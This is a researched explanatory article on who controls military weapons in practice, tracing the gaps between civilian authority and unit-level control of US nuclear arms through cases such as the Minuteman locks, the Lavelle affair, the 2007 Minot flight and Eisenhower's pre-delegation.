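# Who really controls military weapons: civilian leaders or the units that operate them

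## What does it take to control a weapon?

Civilian control of the military is the principle that a country's political leaders, not its officers, decide when and how its armed forces use their weapons. Other people nearly always store, maintain, program and fire those weapons, and leaders can be wrong about what those people have done. In January 2004 Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, told the former missile officer Bruce Blair that he had personally made sure the country's Minuteman nuclear missiles had locks to prevent unauthorised launch. According to *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004), the missiles did have the locks, but the Air Force command that ran them had set every lock to zeros, a combination all the crews knew. The Air Force denies this, and Blair (2015) has defended the claim by citing its technical manuals.

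Formal authority is the legal right to order, forbid or stop the use of a weapon. Practical control is the ability to make the weapon work, or to keep it from working, regardless of the law. McNamara had the authority to insist on locks but, if Blair is right, had much less practical control than he believed. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) made the same distinction in *Pressing the Button*, after studying the nine nuclear-armed states: "Authority is not the same thing as ability." In most of these countries, if not all, the authority is held much higher in the chain of command than the ability.

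In the United States, only the president has formal authority to use nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces that rule largely to policy tradition, with legal support from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The National Security Council wrote the rule down in 1948, and the Pentagon restated it in 2024. President Kennedy saw no logic in it, saying of the president, "History had given him this power." The bombing of Hiroshima came before the rule, and President Harry Truman had little to do with the order. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, drafted the directive, and the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved it. Truman did not start this process, but he could have stopped the bombing and chose not to.

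### The five parts of practical control

A government can easily assign authority over a weapon, but practical control is harder to transfer because different people hold different parts of it. An ordinary example is a squadron that flies armed drones from an airfield near the fighting, with crews who may sit in another country. Details differ between air forces, but control is divided roughly as follows.

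| Part of practical control | What it consists of | Who has it in the squadron |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Physical possession of the weapon and responsibility for guarding it | The ground crews who store the missiles and load them onto the aircraft |
| Means to enable it | The codes, keys, switches or software that let the weapon work | The pilot and sensor operator, whose consoles arm, release and guide the missile |
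| Knowledge of its state | Knowing where the weapon is, whether it is live and whether it works | Maintainers and loaders at first hand; commanders through their reports |
| Communications | The links that carry orders down and reports up | Signals staff and, often, satellite operators outside the squadron |
| Willingness | The readiness of the people who execute an order to do so | Everyone from the officer who clears the strike to the crew that fires |

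Neither the head of government nor the defence minister appears in the right-hand column. Most leaders accept this for conventional weapons, and some officers would like the formal permission to fire to move down the chain of command as well. In 2014 the retired US Air Force general Dave Deptula argued for giving it to "the people who are closest to the problem". Feaver and Geers quote him in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, their study of orders given in advance.

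Nuclear weapons are where political leaders have tried hardest to take back some of the five parts, starting with custody. The United States gave custody of its first bombs to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Soviet Union gave custody of its own to the KGB, its security service. Slocombe (2006), in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons*, sees both choices as a sign that politicians of every kind deeply distrusted complete military control. Over time, the armed forces of most nuclear states gained effective physical control of the deployed weapons, and the United States tried to compensate with devices that keep a weapon from working without some "key" from the political leadership.

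Lewis and Tertrais distinguish two kinds of code. An authentication code proves that the person giving an order has the right to give it. An enabling code unlocks the missile or the warhead. A coded lock, called a permissive action link on American nuclear weapons, keeps the weapon from working until someone enters the enabling code. An American president carries only authentication codes, and can lose them. Knight-Boyle recounts that after the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff stripped off his clothes and threw them away with the card that bore his codes. Reagan still had his legal authority, but he no longer had the card to prove it. The FBI later recovered the card from a hospital trash can.

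Leaders can lose control of a weapon because they don't know where it is, even when everything else is in order. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly loaded six nuclear weapons onto a B-52 bomber in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. According to *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux 2019), a dissertation on nuclear command, they sat unprotected on the runway there for about ten hours before anyone noticed what the aircraft was carrying. The Air Force had custody of the weapons the whole time, but no leader could have given a sensible order about them without knowing where they were.

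Slocombe's account of how a lawful launch order can fail covers the remaining parts of control. An enemy attack may keep the order from arriving, the release keys may not get through, or the people who receive the order may doubt that it is genuine or refuse to carry it out. The quality of the communication links varies enormously between states. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications), mentions rumours that North Korea at one point relied on its mobile phone network, which an enemy would probably jam as soon as a crisis began.

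Officers insist that their willingness to carry out an order can't be taken for granted. Robert Kehler, a retired general and former head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in November 2017 that nothing in the nuclear system happens automatically, that an order must be legal, and that the military "does not blindly follow orders" (*Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019). Lewis and Tertrais report that at least one American submarine captain said he would want confirmation and a justification before obeying a launch order in peacetime. But they doubt how far such resistance would go, because military discipline exists to make people obey, and crews might carry out even an irrational order in the middle of a crisis. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action, so nobody can hesitate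 at the moment of firing.

### Who stands at the top of the chain

Leaders do have the chain of command, the line of superiors through which a lawful order passes from the head of government to the unit that carries it out. In the United States, it runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the operational commanders. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is not formally part of it, but orders normally pass through him and over communications he oversees. Slocombe points out that civilians must control this hierarchy and that it is also their main means of doing so. A president cannot watch every bomber crew, so he relies on officers who are trained to obey their superiors, even when they disagree, and whose careers depend on it.

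Civilian authority at the top of the chain of command takes different forms in different countries. Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes a democratic republic as one in which the public delegates authority to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Among elected governments, Lewis and Tertrais find that parliamentary systems such as Britain and India expect a prime minister to decide with colleagues, regardless of what the law allows, while presidential systems such as France and the United States treat a nuclear order as one person's decision.

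China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party through a Central Military Commission that the party's leader chairs. Outsiders long assumed that China's leaders made nuclear decisions fairly collectively, but Lewis and Tertrais suspect that this may have ended under Xi Jinping. Iran's constitution gives supreme command to a religious leader whom voters do not directly elect and who ranks above the elected president. Where one party or one person rules, "civilian control" means that soldiers obey the political leadership, even if that leadership does not answer to the public.

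The kind of regime matters most when a country loses its leader. Slocombe writes that democracies arguably have an advantage because they can set rules of succession in advance that officers will accept as legitimate in an emergency. Military units need to know whose orders to follow once the leader is gone, and a system built around one man may have no agreed successor.

### Always, never, and by whose decision

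Leaders need a nuclear weapon to always work when they order its use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma, and Arceneaux breaks it into three requirements. The weapon must be reliable, so that an enemy cannot prevent its use by killing the leadership or cutting communications. It must be safe, so that it does not go off by accident. It must also be secure, so that nobody launches it without permission.

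Controlling a weapon is a dilemma because measures that prevent unauthorized use can also obstruct authorized use. If a government adds layers of approval between the order and the launch, a rogue officer has more people to get past, but a genuine order takes longer and can be stopped at any layer. Without those layers, the force can respond within minutes, even to a false order.

Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians must control nuclear weapons far more closely than ordinary ones. This turns the dilemma into what they call a trilemma. The third demand goes beyond "never without authorisation", because an officer who fires under valid standing instructions has authorisation even though no civilian has looked at the situation and decided whether to fire.

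Pre-delegation, which gives commanders permission in advance to use a weapon under stated conditions without a further order, shows the conflict best. It serves "always" because a force with such permission can retaliate even if the capital is gone. Feaver and Geers acknowledge that it also has real merits for civilian control, since elected leaders keep legal authority, can write the conditions as tightly as they like, and can take the decision back once communications return. But for pre-delegation to work, no lock can prevent the commander from using the weapon, and he must hold everything he needs to issue a valid launch order. He can therefore also make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below him, and only his integrity protects against this. Taking the decision back is also hard in a crisis that changes by the minute.

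Other measures strengthen "never" at the expense of "always". A coded lock helps prevent unauthorised use and supports civilian control, but the weapon cannot be used if the code does not arrive. Narang notes that specialists have always understood these locks to delay unauthorised use, not rule it out. Under the two-person rule, no one can complete a nuclear step alone. Some countries split a code in half, some require two simultaneous movements, and some run separate chains of command for launchers and warheads. Each extra person makes a rogue launch less likely, but may be dead, absent or unwilling when a lawful order comes. Civilian custody also makes "always" harder to achieve, because the bombs must change hands before anyone can use them.

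### Keeping the ability at the centre, or handing it out

Feaver's two terms for how nuclear states settle these conflicts have become standard. Under assertive control, central leaders keep the ability to use a weapon by means of locks, codes, or storing warheads apart from their missiles. Under delegative control, commanders in the field have that ability. If communications break down, an assertive system tends to "fail safe", meaning that the weapons stay unused, while a delegative one tends to "fail deadly", because the people holding the weapons can still fire them.

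Narang objects that the two terms describe a state's control arrangements as if they never changed. A weapon that only the centre can use is useless in a war, so every state must at some point give the people who will fire it the ability to do so, but states differ in when they do this. In his reading, the United States did so in peacetime for much of its Cold War force, Pakistan and North Korea would probably do so early in a crisis, and China would wait as long as it could, perhaps until after a nuclear attack. Arceneaux makes a similar argument and calls the early-crisis arrangement "conditional" control. Much of this is inference outside the United States, because governments guard these procedures closely. Narang says that analysts mostly deduce them from a country's general nuclear strategy.

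Timing still matters, because a leader who knows exactly which units can use nuclear weapons in peacetime may be wrong a week into a crisis. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that giving units that ability early in a crisis raises the risk of nuclear use even if neither side crosses the other's red lines. When a government orders warheads taken out of storage and mounted on missiles, the other side may think it is preparing to attack, and the government has less control over its weapons.

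### Where belief and fact come apart

Feaver and Geers warn that gaps open over time between how politicians and officers understand military doctrine. Such gaps arise in five ways. Leaders delegate authority in advance, and they or their successors lose track of how far down the chain of command it has gone. Units neutralise safeguards that get in the way of the mission, as Blair says the missile command did. Reports are misleading, sometimes because someone lied and sometimes because each level passed on a slightly better picture than it received. Units use force that nobody at the top ordered. Units also refuse orders, either openly or by delaying.

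Only some of this is misconduct. Pre-delegation is lawful, and officers who disable a safeguard may believe they are keeping the country's deterrent ready. In many countries, soldiers must refuse an order if carrying it out would plainly be a crime.

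## Why do leaders not know what their forces are doing?

Leaders learn most of what they know about their forces from the forces themselves. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. One party, the principal, hands work to another, the agent, who sees how the work is going and may want something a little different. Feaver's *Armed Servants* applies this idea to civil–military relations, with the civilian executive as the principal and the armed forces as the agent. Leaders choose how closely to monitor the military, and the military chooses whether to do what they asked, which Feaver calls working, or to depart from it, which he calls shirking. A general shirks if he delays carrying out his orders, but also if he bombs beyond them.

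A minister who wants to check how a bomber wing handles its weapons needs inspectors who understand the job, and the wing has to interrupt its work during the inspection. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises Feaver's argument that the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusive it is likely to be. Leaders therefore watch a few things closely and trust their forces with the rest.

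### When shirking pays

In this model, obedience depends on whether the military expects civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. In simplified form, a unit shirks when

gain from shirking > chance of detection × chance of punishment × penalty

Suppose a unit would gain 2 by ignoring a rule, the penalty is 10, and leaders punish half of the violations they detect. If they detect one violation in five, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, so the unit does better by ignoring the rule. If they detect half, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, so the unit does better by complying. The expected penalty equals the gain when the chance of detection is 0.4.

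Suppose the leader believes he detects half of all violations when he really detects one in five. He will wrongly conclude that the unit has no reason to shirk. He may stay wrong for a long time, because he takes the small number of violations he detects as a sign of good discipline. The unit usually has a better idea of the true rate, since it sees how often inspectors come and what they skip.

Punishment matters as much as detection. If a leader detects half of all violations but punishes only three in ten of those, the expected penalty is 1.5, and units again gain by shirking. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real air force, but the formula shows that a leader has to be right about several separate things before he can count on obedience.

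### Duty and deference

Critics object that the model neglects professional norms. Samuel Huntington, whose theory Feaver set out to challenge, held that a professional officer corps obeys because obedience is part of its ethic, as long as politicians let it run its own affairs. On this view, most officers never calculate whether disobeying would be worth it. A defender of the model can reply that it already accounts for norms, because an officer who would be ashamed to disobey gains less by disobeying. That answers the objection but makes the model less useful for prediction, since no outsider can observe the gain and almost any conduct will fit some value of it.

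*Principals with Agency*, a study of American decisions from Ronald Reagan's presidency to Barack Obama's, disputes the idea that civilians give way to officers because they lack information. The military had a near-monopoly on expertise about special operations forces, but presidents had credible advice from elsewhere on cyber operations and nuclear policy. Civilian leaders still ended up with the policy the military preferred in all three areas. Obama was firmly committed to reducing the role of nuclear weapons, and his administration heard competing arguments from inside and outside government, but the military still got the outcome it favoured.

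According to the study, presidents side with officers for political reasons, because doing so wins approval and gives them someone to share the blame with if things go badly. If so, declassifying more information and training more civilian experts would leave the underlying cause in place. The evidence is indirect, because the cases rule out lack of information and leave politics as the most likely remaining cause. The cases also concern policies that leaders adopted knowingly, whereas Feaver's formula is about conduct that leaders may not see. But the two accounts overlap when a leader could find out what his forces are doing and prefers not to ask.

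### The general who bombed too much

General John Lavelle took command of the US Seventh Air Force in Saigon in July 1971. The United States had halted its bombing of North Vietnam in 1968, but reconnaissance aircraft still flew over the North with fighter escorts. Under the rules of engagement, the escorts could attack a missile or anti-aircraft site only if it fired at an American aircraft or was "activated against" one, which in practice meant that the site's radar had locked on to the aircraft. The Air Force called these attacks protective reaction strikes.

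Sergeant Lonnie Franks, an intelligence specialist at Udorn air base in Thailand, wrote to his senator alleging that crews regularly reported enemy fire when there had been none. The letter reached General John Ryan, the Air Force chief of staff, in early March 1972. The Air Force's inspector general concluded that Lavelle had ordered 28 missions that broke the rules, totaling 147 sorties (one sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Ryan removed Lavelle, and a Senate committee voted 14–2 to retire him two ranks lower.

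On those facts, Lavelle was shirking and was likely to get away with it. *Violating Reality* (Clodfelter, 2016) compares the 147 sorties with the 25,000 to 40,000 that the Seventh Air Force flew in the same four months. Between one flight in 170 and one in 270 was in dispute, and the official mission reports gave no reason to single those out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the strikes came to light only through the letter from Franks, who had helped produce the false reports. Franks had little to gain by writing, so his letter supports the critics who stress norms more than it supports the formula.

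*Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later* (Clodfelter, 2026) traces the false reports to a raid on the airfield at Dong Hoi on 23 January 1972. The North Vietnamese had linked their radars, so long-range radars could track an aircraft for the missile crews, who switched on their own radars only at the last moment. Lavelle therefore decided that any American aircraft over the North was always "activated against". When a crew radioed that the enemy had not reacted, he told his staff that they could not report "no reaction". His director of operations, Major General Alton Slay, passed this on to the wing at Udorn as an instruction to say that the enemy had fired. The report form listed four kinds of reaction but not radar, so analysts ticked anti-aircraft fire, and they kept doing so for later missions.

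The wing sent Slay a second report on each mission with what had really happened, and he gave it to Lavelle. From early February 1972, Lavelle sent accurate summaries to his superior, General Creighton Abrams, and they went on to Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and President Nixon. Clodfelter calculates that the raids in these summaries made up 70 per cent of the disputed strikes. Nobody complained about them. The false version was stored in a computer system that, according to Slay, hardly anyone above the rank of sergeant read.

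Clodfelter wants Lavelle's rank restored and reads the evidence in his favour, but much of it does support Lavelle. Lavelle recalled that Laird advised him to interpret the rules liberally in the field and "not come to Washington and ask him", according to WGBH's *Family Fights for Honor of Rogue Vietnam General* (2012). Laird confirmed in 2007 that he had authorised a liberal reading. At a conference in Honolulu in December 1971, an emissary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told field commanders to be more aggressive, recommended raising the number of escorts from 2 to 16 and promised that the Chiefs would not question their choice of targets. On 5 January 1972 Lavelle bombed a radar site at Moc Chau. The Joint Chiefs told Abrams that the raid broke the rules and that he should not repeat it, but they took no further action. The Dong Hoi raid followed eighteen days later, and the chairman of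 the Joint Chiefs praised it to Nixon as an example to follow.

A commander in Lavelle's position would reasonably have seen almost no chance of punishment. His superiors had already detected one violation and let it pass, and the defense secretary had arranged in advance not to be consulted about others. Closer monitoring would have changed little, because the people who could punish him seemed to want the strikes.

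The State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* is the official transcript of Nixon's taped meeting on 3 February 1972 with Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, and Ellsworth Bunker, the ambassador to South Vietnam. Nixon said that protective reaction should now include "preventive reaction" against missile sites, and that Abrams should keep calling it protective reaction. "Who the hell's going to say that they didn't fire?" he asked. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Decades-long push for a general’s exoneration gains new urgency* (2010), Nixon and Kissinger chose not to tell Congress or the public.

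The tape doesn't clear Lavelle completely. The first disputed raids took place on 7 and 8 November 1971, almost three months before the conversation, and they hit airfields, whereas Nixon's new permission covered missile sites. Nixon also wanted the wider strikes to stop from 17 February until his return from China at the start of March, with only protective reaction "in the technical sense" allowed in the meantime. Strikes continued during the trip, and any that were preventive went beyond even the secret permission, though Nixon was receiving daily updates on the strikes.

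In June 1972 Kissinger told Nixon privately that Lavelle "had reason to believe that we wanted him to take aggressive steps". In 2010 he said that Nixon had never formally ordered the bombings and that Lavelle had repeatedly violated existing orders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fight to vindicate general dies in the Senate* (2010). Both statements can be true. Nixon told Kissinger in the same 1972 conversation that it was "a bad rap" for Lavelle, but by the end of the month Nixon had told reporters that the general had exceeded his authorisation.

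Official verdicts on Lavelle have kept changing. An Air Force review board decided in 2009 that he had enough authority for the raids and should get his rank back, and Obama sent the nomination to the Senate. The Armed Services Committee declined to vote on it in December 2010 because its leaders saw apparent inconsistencies in newly released records. A later inquiry under the former FBI director William Webster found Lavelle's earlier service honourable but did not extend that finding to his time in Vietnam. Congress raised him one rank, to lieutenant general, in the defence act for 2025.

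The wing at Udorn did file false reports, on orders that its officers seem to have misunderstood. Nixon and Kissinger hid a change of policy from Congress and the public. It is much less clear that Lavelle deceived his superiors. In Feaver's terms, Lavelle was shirking if civilians wanted him to follow the written rules, and working if they wanted him to act on their private encouragement.

### Officials who keep things from the president

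James Jeffrey, the departing US envoy for Syria, told Defense One in November 2020 that his team had always played "shell games" to keep leaders from seeing clearly how many American troops were there. President Trump had agreed in 2019 to leave roughly 200, and Jeffrey said the real number was a lot higher. Jeffrey, a civilian diplomat, was pleased with the result because the troops had stayed. Feaver's model has one principal and one agent, but a president learns about his forces through several layers of officials, any of whom may prefer that he not know. The troops in Syria could have obeyed every order they received while the president was wrong about their number.

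The public figure later settled at about 900. On 19 December 2024 the Pentagon's press secretary, Major General Pat Ryder, announced that the number was about 2,000 and described the additional troops as temporary forces on rotation. The correction is weaker evidence of deceit than Jeffrey's admission, because if a department counts only its longer deployments, each official can pass on the figure of 900 in good faith, even though it misleads anyone who reads it as the number of soldiers on the ground.

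Leaders can also lawfully give up knowledge by delegating. Feaver and Geers, writing before Trump changed the rules, argued that cyber conflict creates the same pressures that once led presidents to pre-delegate nuclear use: attacks are fast and come as a surprise, and only specialists understand the technology. But the armed forces have never fought a nuclear war under pre-delegated authority, whereas someone is attacking American networks almost all the time. Forces are therefore likely to use advance permission regularly in cyberspace, and a president who has granted it will fall behind on what they are doing unless they report back.

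In August 2018 Trump signed a classified directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, that let the secretary of defense approve certain offensive cyber operations without seeking White House approval each time. In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had been placing computer code inside Russia's power grid. Two administration officials told the paper they believed Trump had not been briefed in any detail. Others said officials were reluctant to tell him much because they feared he would cancel the operations or discuss them with foreign officials. Trump called the story untrue.

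If the report was right, the operations may well have been within the authority the president had delegated. Withholding the details from him was a separate problem, because a president can't revoke or narrow a permission if he doesn't know how his officials are using it. The evidence is thin, though. It comes from anonymous officials, two of whom described only what they believed, and the president denied the report.

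### Six warheads nobody meant to move

Leaders can lose track of a weapon without anyone deceiving them. In August 2007, the Air Force mistakenly flew six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads from Minot, North Dakota, to Barksdale, Louisiana. The B-52 was supposed to carry twelve missiles with inert payloads, six on each of two pylons. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), munitions staff at Minot decided to replace one of the pylons with another that had parts closer to their expiry dates. They changed the movement plan but not the internal documents that crews worked from. The crews therefore fetched the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads and looked the same from outside as inert ones.

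Four groups had to check the payloads, and none followed the procedure: the crew that opened the storage facility, the convoy crew, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew. The aircrew's officer inspected only one of the two pylons, which happened to be the one with inert missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The convoy crew at Barksdale did follow the procedure and found the warheads. Senator Carl Levin said in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) that nobody had noticed they were missing for more than 36 hours.

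The four groups were more likely to skip their checks together because all of them believed the missiles were inert, and each could assume that the people before it had looked. If each group had skipped its check one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would have skipped it on the same move only once in 10,000 moves.

Crews had been taking shortcuts since before the mistake. The first check should take about 45 minutes, and nothing else may happen in the facility until it is complete, but crews had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer during it. Minot had once marked inert missiles with orange cones and placards on several sides, but by 2007 it used a sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon instead. The Air Force had also dropped a rule that each crew sign for bomber weapons by serial number when it took them over. Some crews did not think "verify" meant looking at the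 payload. If Blair is right about the Minuteman locks, missile units had simplified a safeguard in much the same way decades earlier.

Feaver's formula explains the shortcuts quite well, because they saved time on every move and were unlikely to be detected. The Defense Science Board's task force found that nobody above the wing had adequately reviewed the changes and that inspections at several levels had missed them. Some inspections required the unit to prepare only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the task force, told senators that inspections had become so limited that they no longer really demonstrated readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. A leader who read the inspection results would have greatly overestimated his chance of finding out about the shortcuts.

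The formula doesn't explain the flight, since nobody chose to move live warheads or gained anything by it. No one seems to have lied about it either. Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell testified that the Air Force promptly told the president and the secretary of defense. He blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases. Welch's task force thought the problem extended well beyond that group, and its evidence was better, because other crews it questioned were just as confused about the rules.

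For at least a decade, the Pentagon had also been receiving credible reports of declining attention to nuclear weapons, with little lasting response. Its leaders could have known that the checks were deteriorating, even though they could not have known about the pylon.

After the flight, the Air Force removed seven leaders from their posts and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. In June 2008 the defense secretary, Robert Gates, accepted the resignations of the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff. Such penalties may discourage shortcuts, but they can't deter people from mistakes they don't know they are making. The task force focused more on detecting mistakes. It wanted armed and inert missiles stored in separate buildings, a signature and a serial-number check at every handover, and inspections that tested a unit's whole nuclear commitment.

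## Who could fire American nuclear weapons during the Cold War?

The Minot flight could happen only because the Air Force stored live warheads itself. The first American law on nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, instead gave custody of every weapon to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians, and let the president release weapons to the armed forces when he chose. By 1960 the armed forces had most of the weapons, and a few commanders had permission to use them in an emergency without asking anyone.

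### How civilian custody ended

In July 1945 Brigadier General Thomas Farrell signed a receipt for the plutonium in the first test bomb, taking custody of it from the Los Alamos scientists on the Army's behalf. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) begins with that receipt. The Army had to hand over its stockpile to the new Atomic Energy Commission in the last weeks of 1946.

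The commission always shared control of the bombs with the military. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes how the commission had custody of the bombs while a joint military organisation guarded them and would assemble them in wartime. Soldiers had to do nearly everything needed to use a bomb, but only after civilians had handed it over.

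Officers wanted to end the handover. In November 1947 General Lewis Brereton, who chaired the liaison committee between the services and the commission, wrote to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, that the forces needed "actual custody of the completed weapons" to be ready at all times. Lilienthal thought that instant access would not help the services, because they had no experience of handling, storing or maintaining the bombs. According to the Department of Defense, Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, also considered the weapons too complicated for the military to maintain. In 1948 the liaison committee itself admitted that the forces lacked the staff and training, though they could hardly gain experience while civilians kept the bombs.

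During the Berlin crisis of 1948, James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, asked Truman to settle who should have custody of the bomb. At a meeting on 21 July, Forrestal argued that divided responsibility could cause fatal confusion in an attack, and that crews had to know a weapon's defects before they could trust it. Lilienthal answered that the bomb was no ordinary weapon and that its custody involved the president's constitutional powers. Truman had already told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop one. Two days after the meeting, Truman sided with the commission.

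Truman's reasons were mixed. Forrestal wrote in his diary that Truman had cited the coming election and said they could revisit the question afterwards. But in April 1949, after winning the election, Truman told the commission's scientific advisers that he had no reason to think he would change his mind. He also had grounds to doubt the services' discipline. In May 1948 he had given each of the Joint Chiefs written instructions containing a reprimand. His budget director, James Webb, told Lilienthal afterwards that handing atomic bombs to such "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services" was a terrible prospect.

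Truman's refusal eroded anyway, largely because of how engineers had built the early bombs. The nuclear core was a separate piece that had to go into the bomb before use, so the government could send the rest of the bomb to a military base without giving anyone there a working weapon. In June 1950 the commission handed over 90 sets of non-nuclear parts for training. After the Korean War broke out, Truman let the military take others abroad, and by the end of July there were 89 in Britain. In March 1951 the commission's chairman called its custody an empty concept, because the military was already doing so much of the work. On 6 April Truman released nine complete bombs and assigned them personally to General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff.

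Eisenhower went much further. In 1953 he approved sending cores to Guam and aircraft carriers, and in 1954 the military got authority to keep complete weapons in Britain, Morocco and West Germany. The first two columns of figures below come from Wainstein and colleagues, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Year | Weapons held by the commission | Weapons held by the military | Military share |
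|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

These numbers understate the change, because some of the commission's custody had become nominal. In August 1955 Eisenhower directed it to keep custody of the more powerful weapons at military bases. But a June 1956 agreement allowed it to name military officers as its custodians, so officers could hold weapons that its custody was meant to keep from the military. The commission later sent Kennedy's White House a paper that described the spring of 1956 as the end of any concerted effort to uphold civilian control. According to the paper, the transfers planned for the 1960 and 1961 budget years left the commission with less than a tenth of the stockpile.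 In *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, the White House aide Sam Belk took the paper as a plea to keep custody and thought it made that plea poorly.

The military's case had become stronger because by 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and aircraft to deliver them, so a slow handover could prevent the United States from retaliating. The commission estimated that an order would take twelve minutes to get from the president to a storage site. Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, replied that this assumed ideal conditions. Crews would also have had to collect the weapons after the order arrived. However, civilian custody had been a physical obstacle to unauthorised use, and the government did not replace it with another one at the time. Until coded locks arrived in the 1960s, mainly discipline and procedure kept a crew with a complete bomb from using it without authorisation.

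Custody rules could still prevent the people who would fire a nuclear weapon from doing so on their own. As late as 1969, the National Guard manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States. Guardsmen did not work for the Department of Defense, so they could not have custody of the nuclear warheads for their own missiles. A federal detachment at each site controlled access to a plug that armed the warhead.

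### What LeMay said he would have done

General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range bomber force, in 1948, when the Atomic Energy Commission still had all the bombs. Decades later, in a group interview that the Air Force published, he recalled that this had worried him, so he sent someone to talk to the man who held the key to the storage site. If he woke up one morning and Washington was gone, LeMay said, "I was going to take the bombs." The man raised no objection, and LeMay believed they had an understanding.

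LeMay's account of what he would have done next changed as he talked. He first said that he would at least have had the bombs loaded and ready. When General Leon Johnson, another retired officer present, objected that he could not have released them, LeMay said that under certain circumstances he would have. He gave the example of half the country being destroyed and no orders coming, then added that he might not have waited that long. Later he said he doubted that he would have retaliated if Washington had been the only target. Johnson worried that readers might conclude that LeMay, or anyone else, could have started a nuclear war by himself.

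This account comes from memory. LeMay could not remember the man's name or the date, and General Jack Catton, who had served under him, could only agree that it was probably around 1948 or 1949. LeMay was also proud, and he was describing his own readiness to act. But the story fits what is known about the storage sites, where soldiers guarded bombs that belonged to civilians. Even if LeMay had taken the bombs, he could not have struck quickly. One of his senior officers later estimated that the atomic bomber group in those years would have needed five or six days to collect its bombs and reach a forward base, even with a presidential order.

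### Eisenhower's permission in advance

Commanders who had custody of nuclear weapons still needed authority to use them. Eisenhower gave them some, starting with air defence. In February 1955 a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised him that officers would hardly have time to ask permission before firing at incoming bombers. The panel wanted nuclear warheads to become the main weapon against aircraft and the military to have authority in advance to use them. Supporters of such warheads argued that a large blast would make up for poor aim and, at high altitude, do little harm on the ground.

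Eisenhower signed an authorisation to use nuclear weapons in air defence on 18 April 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal. The Archive, a private research group in Washington, has obtained most of the released documents on the subject.

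Eisenhower was more cautious about other uses. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a February 1957 version of the authorisation that ruled out a nuclear response to minor attacks. It limited commanders to the size and number of weapons they needed and required them to report to the president at once. Eisenhower approved the general authorisation that May. Officials then spent more than two years turning it into instructions for individual commanders.

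The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in late 1959 Eisenhower approved instructions for the heads of Atlantic Command, European Command and Strategic Air Command. Other commanders received them too. Burr's *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001) reports that Eisenhower expected only six or seven people to read them, each of whom would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else.

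The rules depended on the kind of attack. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, summarised them in a September 1964 memorandum that the National Security Archive later published. The table combines his summary with the text of the instructions.

| Situation | What a commander could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines threatening the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them without consulting the president | Only against military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
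| A major attack on US forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces | Had to try to consult the president; no automatic attack on Soviet territory |
| A nuclear attack on the United States | For the head of Strategic Air Command, order retaliation against the Soviet Union | Only if he could not reach the president and knew that the attack had really happened |

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the commander's authority to fire nuclear weapons lasted only until he could communicate with the president or a lawful successor. He also had to make sure that nobody assumed this authority "through accident or misinformation".

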